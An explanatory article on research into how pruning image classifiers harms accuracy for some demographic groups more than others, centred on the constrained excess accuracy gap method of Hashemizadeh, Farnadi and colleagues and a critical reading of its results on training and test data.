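# Golnoosh Farnadi and colleagues on how pruning and compressing AI models harms some groups more than others

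## How pruning was found to hurt some groups more than others, 2019 to 2023

Engineers prune a neural network by deleting most of the numbers inside it, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. A pruned network often classifies images nearly as accurately overall as the original, but it can become much less accurate on a small group of people. If a group appears in 5% of the test images, the network can lose 20 percentage points of accuracy on that group while its overall accuracy falls by only one point, which many engineers would accept. From 2019 on, researchers looked for such losses and found them, though later evidence on how general they are is mixed.

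As a remedy, *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring each group's loss of accuracy and retraining the pruned network under a limit on how much more accuracy any group may lose than the network loses overall. Golnoosh Farnadi, of McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, is the fourth of six authors. Meraj Hashemizadeh and Juan Ramirez were joint first authors, and the others are Rohan Sukumaran, Simon Lacoste-Julien and Jose Gallego-Posada. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

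### Weights, sparsity and retraining

A network turns a photograph into a prediction through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To set the weights during training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, which rises as the predicted probabilities get further from the right answers. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Setting a weight to zero later removes its contribution to every prediction.

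Phones, cameras and other small devices lack the memory and battery power for large networks. Small networks trained from scratch had not matched large ones cut down to the same size, so engineers train a large network, called the dense model, and prune it into a sparse model by removing weights. Sparsity is the share of prunable weights they remove, so at 90% sparsity, one in ten remains.

In gradual magnitude pruning, the most common method in the studies below, a program ranks the weights by absolute value, sets the smallest few to zero, and trains the rest to make up for the missing ones. It repeats this until it reaches the target sparsity, the share of weights set to zero. In *Balancing Act*, the program removes weights once per pass through the training data for the first 15 passes. Further training of the sparse model is called fine-tuning, and plain fine-tuning aims only to lower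 the average loss. Neither the ranking nor the average takes account of who is in the pictures, so little stops the program from removing a weight that matters only for a rare kind of face.

Researchers call the resulting inequality the "disparate impact" of pruning, a phrase with an older legal meaning. In American employment law, it describes a rule that looks neutral, such as a hiring test, but excludes one protected group much more than others. An employer can be liable for such a rule without intending to discriminate, unless the job requires it. In the pruning literature, the phrase means only the unequal change in accuracy across groups when a sparse model replaces a dense one. These groups may be races or breeds of dog. A sparse model that exactly preserves the dense model's inequalities has no disparate impact in this sense, however unfair both models are.

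### The first measurements

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity so that they would not mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, average accuracy fell from 76.7% for the dense models to 72.6% at 90% sparsity. The team then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed differently from overall accuracy, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The difference was significant for 170 classes at 50% sparsity, 372 at 70% and 637 at 90%. Some of these classes gained relative to the rest, but the average drop was far larger than the average gain. The count of 68 classes at 30% sparsity means little, because a 5% threshold applied to 1,000 classes flags about 50 by chance.

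The same team identified the images for which the networks' most common answer changed after pruning, about one in ten ImageNet test images at 90% sparsity. In a sample that 85 volunteers examined, 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks trained to decide whether a person was blond, using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for sex, age and appearance. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false-positive rate, the share of non-blond people whom the model calls blond, rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%, and the team concluded that pruning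 preserves average accuracy by giving up accuracy on rare combinations of attributes.

Those are relative increases, and small starting rates inflate them. Converting them back into error rates gives a less simple picture:

| Group | False positives, dense → 95% sparse | False negatives, dense → 95% sparse | All errors, dense → 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
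| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| Younger people | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 5.2% → 6.2% |
| Older people | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 5.7% → 7.8% |

Women lost about three times as much accuracy as men in percentage points, the measure that *Balancing Act* later adopted. Older people fared worse than younger ones in every column. Pruning still affects groups unevenly when the losses are converted to percentage points, but which sex it harms more depends on the type of error counted.

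Michela Paganini of Facebook conducted a much larger survey in *Prune Responsibly* (2020), training and pruning 120,906 image classifiers with four network designs, eight datasets and several pruning methods. Paganini then fitted a regression to the accuracy of each class, controlling for sparsity and for how well the dense model had done on that class. Classes with fewer training examples still did worse after pruning, as did classes with more complex images, with complexity measured by how varied the pixel values were.

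Paganini also examined one digit-recognition network whose test data recorded who had written each digit. At about 98.6% sparsity, its accuracy fell from roughly 97% to 78%. The drop was about equal across the three groups of writers, one of high-school students and two of employees of the US standards agency, but it differed between individuals. For one writer, accuracy fell from 100% to 47.7%. Accuracy tended to fall more for people with slanted handwriting. An audit by group would have missed these differences because they followed handwriting style, which the dataset did not label.

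### Why some groups lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offered a mathematical explanation. They define a group's excessive loss, R(a), as the loss on group *a* after pruning minus the loss on it before. Let d be the distance between the old weights and the new, with deleted weights counted as zeros. Then

R(a) ≤ ‖g(a)‖ × d + ½ × λ(a) × d² + a remainder of order d³

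Here g(a) is the gradient of the group's loss, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Its length, ‖g(a)‖, is the gradient norm. The term λ(a) is the sharpest upward curvature of the group's loss around the trained weights (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Pruning moves the weights by the same distance d for every group, but the loss can rise more for a group with a larger gradient norm or λ(a).

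Smaller groups tend to have a steeper loss slope when training ends. Training stops where the average loss is flat, so with two groups, their slopes, each multiplied by the group's size, must cancel. If one group is nine times as large as the other, its slope is a ninth as steep. With more groups, size alone no longer determines which slopes are steepest, but Tran and colleagues observed the same trend on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. As they pruned a network trained to identify a person's ethnicity, accuracy on white faces, 42% of the data, held steady or rose, while accuracy on the group "Others", 7% of the data, dropped sharply.

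Curvature depends on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer flips. For a yes-or-no question, the team's bound on the curvature contains the term p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "yes." This term is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a group whose members are mostly near 0.5 has a higher bound. This makes intuitive sense, because a small disturbance is enough to flip an answer when p is close to 0.5.

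The formula gives only an upper limit on each group's loss. A group may lose less than its limit, and the groups with the highest limits may not be the ones that lose the most. The expansion behind the formula is also most reliable for small changes to the weights, and removing nine in ten may not be a small change. The theory helps explain the pattern, and the correlations on UTKFace support it, but it can't predict how much a given group will lose.

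Closeness to a decision boundary helps explain one case that group size does not. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, pruned a race classifier for FairFace, a dataset built to have similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. Hispanic faces were the second-largest group, but the unpruned model was least accurate on them, at 59.6%, which suggests that many of them lay near a boundary. Magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity cut accuracy on Hispanic faces to 8.6%, while accuracy on East Asian faces went from 77.6% to 78.3%. The example is extreme partly because race was both the group and what the model had to predict, so a model that almost never outputs "Hispanic" fails nearly every Hispanic face. Overall accuracy also fell from 72.0% to 47.9%, a drop that anyone testing the model would have noticed.

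### Two early remedies

If unequal slopes and curvatures cause the harm, one could train the network under a requirement that they be equal. Tran and colleagues wrote down that version, but it means computing gradients and curvatures for every group at every step, which made training more than ten times slower. Their practical remedy, equalized loss, uses a stand-in. It minimises the average loss subject to the condition that each group's loss equals the average:

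minimise J(θ; D) such that J(θ; Dₐ) = J(θ; D) for every group *a*

where J is the loss, θ the weights, D all the data and Dₐ the data of group *a*. In practice the training program adds a penalty for each group that breaks the condition and adjusts the strength of the penalties as it goes. Engineers can apply this to the dense model, the sparse model or both. In the team's own experiments it narrowed the differences between groups, often more when applied after pruning.

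Hashemizadeh and colleagues object that the equalized loss condition does not take the dense model into account. If the dense model is right on 95% of one group and 80% of another, and pruning lowers both figures by two percentage points, then pruning has affected the groups' accuracy equally, yet equalized loss would still push their losses closer together. That may be a worthy aim, but it differs from making pruning affect the groups equally. Loss is also an indirect measure of accuracy. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 are both right, but their losses are very different.

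FairGRAPE intervenes earlier, when choosing which weights to delete. It scores how important each weight is to each group. Ideally, the score would be the squared change in the group's loss when only that weight is set to zero. Testing millions of weights one at a time is impractical, so Lin and colleagues approximate the score by (slope × weight)², with the slope taken from that group's data. Adding up the scores gives each group a share of the network's total importance. The program then rebuilds each layer from nothing, at each step finding the group whose share has fallen furthest below its share in the unpruned layer and keeping the weight that matters most to that group. When it has kept enough weights, it deletes the rest, retrains the network and starts another round.

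The number of scores grows with the number of weights times the number of groups. Twenty million weights and seven groups require 140 million scores in the first round, and a hundred groups would require two billion. Hashemizadeh and colleagues consider this prohibitive for large models or many groups. Lin and colleagues also tried a shortcut that takes less computation, letting two standard pruning methods choose weights using only non-white faces, but this made the losses across races more uneven. *Balancing Act* examined how both remedies perform on new photographs.

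### Moderate pruning without much added bias

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, a paper at the 2023 CVPR computer-vision conference, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh gave reasons to doubt that heavy pruning always makes a model more biased. They returned to CelebA and pruned networks to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity. When one network learned all 40 facial attributes together, accuracy rose from 90.4% for the dense model to 91.5% at 99% sparsity. Bias rose only slightly up to 90 or 95% sparsity and more clearly beyond that.

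They trained for longer than the 2020 blond-hair study did and ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, which lets the program remove fewer weights from layers that have few to spare. Their main measure, bias amplification, was also different. It compares the model's answers with the truth. If women are 90% of the people who wear earrings but 95% of those the model labels as wearing them, the model has amplified the link between women and earrings by five percentage points. A model could do well on this measure and still lose more accuracy on one group than on another, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

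Pruning added almost no bias to networks trained separately for each attribute, but only because the dense versions were already so biased. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification by sex was about 0.15 in the separately trained dense model and 0.04 in the jointly trained one. At 99.5% sparsity, the jointly trained models were no longer less biased than the separately trained ones.

Iofinova and colleagues also found that part of the problem arose because the jointly trained models gave the rarer answer for each attribute less often as sparsity rose. This was easy to correct. They moved the cut-off between yes and no so that each attribute came up as often as it should on a separate set of photographs. This reduced bias amplification at every sparsity and nearly removed it up to 90% sparsity. The correction used no information about anyone's sex, age or skin colour.

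## The 2023 proposal: a limit on each group's extra loss of accuracy

Unlike that correction, constrained excess accuracy gaps (CEAG), the method Hashemizadeh and colleagues proposed, needs a group label on every training image. The labels let a program compare each group's accuracy in the dense and sparse models and limit each group's extra loss of accuracy while it fine-tunes the sparse model.

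### Measuring a group's extra loss

Let θ₀ be the weights of the dense model and θ those of the sparse model, and write A(θ; D) for the share of the images in D that a network with weights θ classifies correctly. The accuracy gap is the dense model's accuracy minus the sparse model's. It has one value for all the data and one for each group *a*:

Δ = A(θ₀; D) − A(θ; D)

Δ(a) = A(θ₀; Dₐ) − A(θ; Dₐ)

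A group's excess accuracy gap is the difference between the two:

ψ(a) = Δ(a) − Δ

A positive value means that the group lost more than the data as a whole. The pairwise disparity compares the groups at the two extremes, and is zero only if every group lost the same amount:

Ψ = largest Δ(a) − smallest Δ(a)

The table applies these definitions to a network that predicts a person's race from a UTKFace photograph, after pruning to 92.5% sparsity and plain fine-tuning. The accuracies are averages over five runs, measured on the training photographs.

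| Group | Dense model | Sparse model | Accuracy gap (points) | Excess accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 | −2 |
| Black | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1.7 | −3 |
| Asian | 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | −3 |
| Indian | 99.8% | 96.3% | 3.5 | −1 |
| Others | 99.5% | 69.4% | 30.1 | +25 |
| All the data | about 99.8% | 95.1% | about 5 | 0 |

The pairwise disparity is about 28 points. Four of the five groups have negative excess gaps because the fall in accuracy for "Others" lowers the average. That group makes up only 7% of the photographs but accounts for about two of the five points lost overall.

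Because a group's own loss is part of the average, the excess gap understates how much more a large group loses than everyone else. For a group that makes up a share p of the data, the excess gap equals (1 − p) times the difference between its loss and everyone else's. If a group is half the data, an excess gap of one point means the group lost two points more than the other half. For a group as small as "Others", the excess gap is almost the same as the difference.

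### The limit and its reference point

CEAG lowers the sparse model's average loss, J, while keeping every group's excess gap at or below a tolerance, ε:

minimise J(θ; D) such that ψ(a) ≤ ε for every group *a*

If overall accuracy falls by five points and ε is one point, no group may lose more than six points. A sparse model can also be more accurate on the training data than the dense model, because it has had extra training. If overall accuracy rises by two points and ε is one point, each group must gain at least one point.

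The limit uses the dense model as its baseline because dense models are often already unequal, which is also why Hashemizadeh and colleagues objected to equalized loss. The dense FairFace model that they pruned correctly identified the race of 90.9% of Black people in the training photographs but only 68.0% of Hispanic people. A network held to equal accuracy could close that gap by getting worse at recognising Black people. The limit includes a tolerance because a network with few weights left may be unable to spread its losses of accuracy exactly evenly.

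### Why the limit applies only to extra losses

CEAG does not limit how much better than average a group may do. Hashemizadeh and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because only a small group can move far from the average without shifting the average too.

The arithmetic supports them, because the excess gaps, each multiplied by its group's share of the data, always add up to zero. If no other group's gap exceeds ε, the loss of accuracy for a group with share p can be at most ε × (1 − p)/p smaller than the overall loss. With a tolerance of one point, that is about 1.4 points for white people in UTKFace, who make up 42% of the photographs, and about 13 points for "Others". So CEAG can leave a sizeable disparity between two groups only if the group that loses less accuracy is small.

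The team also tried the more obvious approach of limiting the pairwise disparity itself. This worked on UTKFace, with five groups and a tolerance of five points, but failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where they treated each class as a group and allowed ten points. The pairwise disparity depends only on the groups with the largest and smallest gaps, so at each step the limit didn't guide the program's treatment of the other 98 classes. In both experiments, the pressure the program applied to enforce the limit never stopped growing.

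Setting a separate limit for each pair of groups would cover every group again, but 100 groups would need 4,950 limits. Making every excess gap exactly zero may be impossible because accuracy changes in steps. For a group of 200 images, for example, each step is half a percentage point.

The remaining option is to keep each excess gap between −ε and +ε, which would limit the pairwise disparity to at most 2ε. Hashemizadeh and colleagues expected this to fail because the program estimates accuracy from a few images at a time. A noisy estimate would often fall outside such a narrow range even when the true value is inside it, and the pressure on the network would keep rising. Their concern is plausible, but they didn't test it.

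### How the training works

To enforce the limits, the program gives each group a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how strongly the group's limit counts in training. Mathematicians usually write it λ, but here it is m(a), since λ(a) stood for curvature earlier. The multipliers turn the limited problem into a single expression:

J(θ; D) + the sum over all groups of m(a) × (ψ(a) − ε)

The program changes the weights to lower this expression and the multipliers to raise it. While a group is over its limit, ψ(a) − ε is positive, so the program raises the expression by increasing that group's multiplier. The larger multiplier penalizes the violation more heavily when the program next adjusts the weights.

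The difficulty is that ψ(a) depends on accuracy, which has no usable gradient. A tiny change to a weight usually flips no answers at all, so accuracy stays flat and then jumps, and the program can't tell which direction would improve it. Hashemizadeh and colleagues solved this with proxy constraints, a technique that Andrew Cotter and colleagues published in 2019. When adjusting the weights, the program replaces ψ(a) with a stand-in that has the same form but uses loss:

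s(a) = [J(θ; Dₐ) − J(θ₀; Dₐ)] − [J(θ; D) − J(θ₀; D)]

The multipliers need no gradient for the accuracies, only the size of the violation, so they can follow true accuracy. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of training images, 128 at a time for UTKFace and CIFAR-100, and runs them through the sparse model.
2. For each group, it records which answers were right and keeps the 40 most recent results. This record is called a replay buffer.
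3. It computes each group's accuracy from the buffer and compares it with the dense model's accuracy, which it measured once at the start, to get ψ(a). Until a group's buffer is full, it treats that group's excess gap as zero.
4. It adds η × (ψ(a) − ε) to each multiplier, where η is a small step size. All multipliers start at zero, and the program resets any that would become negative to zero.
5. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers J(θ; D) plus the sum of m(a) × s(a), using the new multipliers.

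In the UTKFace example, "Others" had an excess gap of 25 points. The team set ε to one point and η to 0.002 for that task. With accuracy written as a fraction, the multiplier for "Others" would rise by 0.002 × (0.25 − 0.01), or about 0.0005, per batch. If the gap did not shrink, the multiplier would reach 0.1 after about 200 batches.

The dense model's losses are fixed, so they don't affect the gradient, which is a weighted average of the groups' gradients. CEAG gives more weight to images from groups that have lost too much accuracy. With a multiplier of 0.1 for "Others" and zero for every other group, the "Others" share of the total weight rises from 7% to about 16%. Equalized loss also reweights the groups, but by their current losses rather than by the accuracy they have lost.

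A multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it can stay high after a group has come back within its limit. In a thesis defence, Gallego-Posada (2024), the senior author of the CEAG paper, described how this can make training overshoot and swing back and forth. One fix is to make the multiplier also respond to whether the violation is growing or shrinking. This damping is equivalent to an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian method (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, 2025). CEAG uses the plain updates, without damping, and no theorem guarantees that they will end within the limits for neural networks.

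### What the replay buffers add

Without buffers, the program would have to estimate each group's accuracy from a single batch. A batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images contains one or two images per class on average, so the estimate for a class would often be 0% or 100%. A buffer of 40 results covers about 31 batches of CIFAR-100. A longer buffer would give a steadier estimate, but more of its results would come from earlier versions of the network.

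Even 40 results give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is about 3.4 points, which is larger than most of the tolerances in the experiments. The method can still work because each estimate changes the multiplier only slightly, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many batches.

The buffers helped CEAG only slightly. On CIFAR-100 at 95% sparsity, its largest excess gap on the training data was 5.7 points with buffers of 40 and 5.8 without any. Adding buffers to equalized loss helped more, reducing its largest excess gap at 92.5% sparsity from 9.8 points to 5.7.

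The published pseudo-code for reading the buffers differs from the definitions in two ways. It reverses the sign of ψ(a), which, if implemented as written, would raise the multipliers of the groups that lost the least accuracy. It also gives every group equal weight when estimating the sparse model's overall accuracy, although the definition of ψ(a) gives every image equal weight. In the UTKFace example, equal group weights would put overall accuracy at 91.7% instead of 95.1%, and the excess gap for "Others" at 22 points instead of 25. This discrepancy would shrink as the groups' accuracies came closer together.

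CEAG adds little to training time or memory use. Pruning and fine-tuning a CIFAR-100 network with 100 limits took a median of 64 minutes and 28 seconds with CEAG, 2% longer than with plain fine-tuning. The five plain runs ranged from 60 to 72 minutes, so a 2% difference is well within the ordinary variation. The only extra data CEAG keeps in memory are 100 multipliers and 4,000 records of right or wrong answers. The published code for FairGRAPE took more than 90 hours when the team ran it on UTKFace, with far fewer groups.

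### Limits or penalties

Engineers more often handle such requirements with penalties. They would add the stand-ins to the loss with weights that stay fixed during training. An engineer can't tell from a penalty weight of 0.1 how much accuracy a group will lose, so they have to train the network, check the result, change the weight and train again. With 100 groups, there are 100 weights to tune. A tolerance of one percentage point directly states the limit on each group's extra loss of accuracy, and anyone with the two models and the labelled data can check whether the sparse model meets it.

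*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), by Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, made this argument before CEAG, for the requirement that a model reach a chosen level of sparsity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien extended it to deep learning in general in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025). All three co-wrote the CEAG paper, so they are defending their own approach.

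They repeated one of the 2022 experiments, training a digit-recognition network to keep half its weights by adjusting the strength of a single penalty. The network kept 84.5% of its weights at a strength of 0.001 and 25.3% at a strength of 1. They needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of 50%.

In another test, a small classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them produced an average of 70%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that worked.

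They also argue that sometimes no penalty weight will work. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°. With a penalty, the task becomes minimising cos x + c × sin x. When c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which keeps sin x far lower than the limit requires, so no value of c gives 30°. A Lagrange multiplier finds the answer, but only with damping. The plain updates that CEAG uses either swing around 30° or get stuck at one end.

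The example is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks, because its penalty applies to sin x even when sin x is within the limit. A hinge penalty applies only to the part above 0.5, and in this problem it gives exactly 30° for any weight above about 1.73. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), which describes penalties as the default method in deep learning, notes that a hinge penalty can be exact once its weight is large enough. A hinge penalty can also include a tolerance that is easy to interpret. The main argument for using multipliers instead of a hinge penalty is the tuning they save.

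There is also a theoretical reason why moderate penalties often work well. In the statistical problems that *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) analyses, the correct multipliers tend towards zero as the amount of data grows, so a penalty gives nearly the same answer as a limit. According to the paper, this may not hold in deep learning, where a model can have far more weights than there are observations. That caveat applies to the UTKFace network, which still has about 199,000 weights at 92.5% sparsity, for a dataset of just over 20,000 photographs.

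Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences, and that limits are for requirements a model must meet. Whoever deploys the model has to decide whether limiting a group's extra loss is a requirement. In Gallego-Posada's view, setting the limit in advance makes researchers accountable, because they can't adjust the standard to fit the result. The CEAG experiments only partly followed this principle. For each task and sparsity, the team ran plain fine-tuning, measured the largest excess gap and then chose a tolerance below it. The tolerances ranged from 0.25 to 5 points, so they reflect how difficult each task was rather than a judgement about how much extra loss is acceptable.

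Changing the tolerance, ε, also had little effect in the one experiment that tested this. On UTKFace at 92.5% sparsity, the team set ε to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 points, and the largest excess gap on the training data was 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.9 points respectively. On average, the gap stayed within only the loosest limit and exceeded the others by up to 0.9 points.

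## What the experiments showed: equal losses on training data, little gain on new data

On the training photographs, CEAG usually kept every group's extra loss within the limit. On new photographs, it did slightly better than plain fine-tuning and about as well as equalized loss. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried, including their own, failed to remove the disparity on unseen data.

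### Fifteen comparisons

The team trained MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, on UTKFace; ResNet-34, which is nearly ten times larger, on FairFace; and CifarResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. The two face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, each had three tasks: predicting race with people grouped by race, predicting race with people grouped by both race and gender, and predicting gender with people grouped by race. On CIFAR-100, each image class was a group. The team pruned the UTKFace networks to 85%, 90% and 92.5% sparsity, the CIFAR-100 networks to 90%, 92.5% and 95%, and the FairFace networks to 99%, which makes 15 combinations of task and sparsity.

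They ran each method five times per combination with different random seeds. All five runs started from the same dense model, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the results would change with another dense model.

They compared CEAG with plain fine-tuning, with a version of equalized loss that they had improved with replay buffers, and with early stopping, which here means plain fine-tuning but keeping the network from the pass through the data that gave the highest test accuracy. For FairGRAPE they copied the published FairFace results, because its code was too slow to rerun.

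The table shows the largest excess accuracy gap of any group, in percentage points, averaged over the five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task and sparsity | Images | Plain fine-tuning | Equalized loss | CEAG | CEAG's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace race, groups by race and gender, 90% | Training | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 3 |
| | Test | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 1.0 | |
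| UTKFace race, groups by race, 92.5% | Training | 25.3 ± 3.4 | 12.5 ± 1.1 | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1 |
| | Test | 2.5 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | |
| FairFace race, groups by race, 99% | Training | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 2 |
| | Test | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | |
| CIFAR-100, groups by class, 92.5% | Training | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 2 |
| | Test | 14.3 ± 3.4 | 13.3 ± 2.4 | 13.8 ± 1.2 | |

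### Results on the training images

On average, CEAG met its limit on the training images in 13 of the 15 combinations. Plain fine-tuning met the same limit in six of those, so the total overstates what CEAG contributed. The team said it set each limit below the gap that plain fine-tuning left, but in those six cases the listed limit equals or exceeds that gap. In the other nine, CEAG met the limit seven times and the equalized loss method met it twice. One success for each method depends on which figure for the limit is right, because the paper gives 2.5 points in one place and 0.25 in another. The larger figure fits the stated procedure better.

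CEAG slightly exceeded its limit in two cases. On UTKFace at 92.5% sparsity, its largest excess gap was 1.1 points against a limit of 1, and on CIFAR-100 at 95%, it was 5.7 against 5. Plain fine-tuning left gaps of 25.3 and 11.1 points in the same cases.

The next table shows which groups gained and lost accuracy in the UTKFace case.

| Group | Training: plain | Training: CEAG | Test: dense | Test: plain | Test: CEAG |
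|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.8% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 86.3% | 85.5% |
| Black | 98.0% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Asian | 98.2% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Indian | 96.3% | 93.9% | 80.7% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| Others | 69.4% | 95.4% | 29.2% | 28.5% | 31.8% |

On the training photographs, CEAG raised accuracy on "Others" by 26 points, while accuracy on each of the remaining groups fell by two to six points compared with plain fine-tuning. It fell more for Black and Asian people than for white people. Overall training accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.4%.

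Early stopping, which engineers use routinely, often made the disparity much worse. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, with groups defined by race and gender, it raised test accuracy from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the largest excess gap rose from 10.0 to 44.8 points on the training images and from 3.1 to 6.9 points on the test images. Training accuracy was 90.5% at the chosen pass and 98.1% at the end, which suggests that the network relearns the rarer faces last. In gender prediction, early stopping changed the largest test gap by at most 0.4 points and reduced it in three of the four cases.

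FairGRAPE did badly at predicting race on FairFace. Its largest excess gap on test images was 10.7 points, compared with 2.0 for CEAG, at almost the same overall accuracy. The two were about equal for gender, at 1.0 and 1.2 points. The comparison is loose because Lin and colleagues started from a different dense model and used their own training settings.

Those settings seem to matter more than the remedy. When Lin and colleagues pruned by magnitude to 99% sparsity, accuracy on Hispanic faces fell to 8.6%. Hashemizadeh and colleagues also pruned a ResNet-34 by magnitude to 99% sparsity on FairFace, then used plain fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy on Hispanic faces was 50.9%. Its largest excess gap was 2.1 points, far below FairGRAPE's, although its training did not take race into account.

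### Results on new images

On the test images, CEAG's average gap met the limit in two of the 15 combinations. It was smaller than plain fine-tuning's in ten, the same in one and larger in four, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 points. Compared with equalized loss, CEAG's gap was smaller in six combinations, the same in three and larger in six. The team writes that CEAG generally achieves lower disparity on test data than the other methods. The results support that claim for plain fine-tuning, by a small margin, but not for equalized loss.

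Tran and colleagues had concluded that their retraining method "largely mitigates" the harm. In the newer experiments, equalizing the groups' training losses reduced the largest test gap on UTKFace by at most 0.5 points when race both defined the groups and was what the model had to predict. On FairFace, it increased the largest gap.

Hashemizadeh and colleagues described this problem more bluntly over time. In their October 2023 preprint, they warned that all the methods "may fail to generalize to unseen data", and in the published introduction they say that the methods do fail. They add in the slides for their conference talk that no method met the limits on the CIFAR-100 test images.

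The CIFAR-100 result is hard to interpret because the test set has only 100 images per class. If pruning harmed every class equally, turning 15% of answers from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, overall accuracy would fall by roughly the amount observed. The measured loss for a single class would still have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the largest of 100 such errors would typically be about 12 points. Most of the 13 or 14 points in the table could therefore be due to chance. A method that treated every class identically would almost certainly exceed a two-point limit, and a half-point difference between methods is not meaningful.

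The UTKFace results are more encouraging for CEAG. At 92.5% sparsity, accuracy on new photographs of Indian people was 2.5 points higher than with plain fine-tuning, and no group's accuracy was more than 0.8 points lower. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was at least as high for all five groups, and 3.1 points higher for Indian people. Perhaps CEAG made the network memorise less, since its training accuracy was two points lower while its test accuracy was one point higher.

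### How the training set can mislead

A network with many weights can memorise its training images. Once it gets nearly all of them right, no group can have lost much more accuracy than another on those images, though groups can still differ on new ones. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, the model with plain fine-tuning classified 99.9% of the training images correctly, and its largest excess gap was 0.4 points. On the test images, the largest excess gap was 12.9 points, though much of that was chance.

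The same problem appears in gender prediction on FairFace, where the samples are not small. After pruning and plain fine-tuning, accuracy for Black people rose from 94.9% to 98.9% on the training photographs but fell from 90.0% to 86.5% on new ones. Every racial group appeared to gain from pruning on the training photographs but lost accuracy on the new ones. CEAG measures only the change on the training photographs, so it had no loss to correct.

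Hashemizadeh and colleagues believed they were the first to document this failure to generalise. That may be true for pruning, but Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had already described it for fairness training in general in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, with penalties for performing differently on men and women, and measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On training images, the average difference between the sexes was only 0.002 without any penalty, so the penalties had very little to reduce. On test images, the difference was 0.047 without a penalty, 0.028 with one of the three penalties, and 0.076 and 0.087 with the other two.

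That test set had only 234 images, too few to show that two of the penalties did harm. The team also held back about 45,000 images for validation, and there the difference was 0.007 without a penalty and between 0.005 and 0.011 with one. This larger sample suggests that the penalties had very little effect. The one penalty that seemed to help on the test images also widened the differences between age groups.

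On UTKFace, by contrast, the results on training data overstate the harm. The dense model correctly classified 99.5% of the "Others" in its training photographs but only 29.2% of those in new ones, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five races. It had evidently memorised the training faces without learning much that applied to other people. Pruning destroyed part of that memory, which explains the 30-point fall on the training photographs. Accuracy on new photographs was already so low that it fell by only 0.7 points. The largest fall on new photographs was 6.9 points, for Indian people.

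Much of the UTKFace result therefore depends on one catch-all category, "Others". Lin and colleagues had dropped it from their own UTKFace experiments because they considered the label ambiguous. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues did the same, test accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, and fine-tuning alone produced a model with low disparity.

### Making the limits hold on new data

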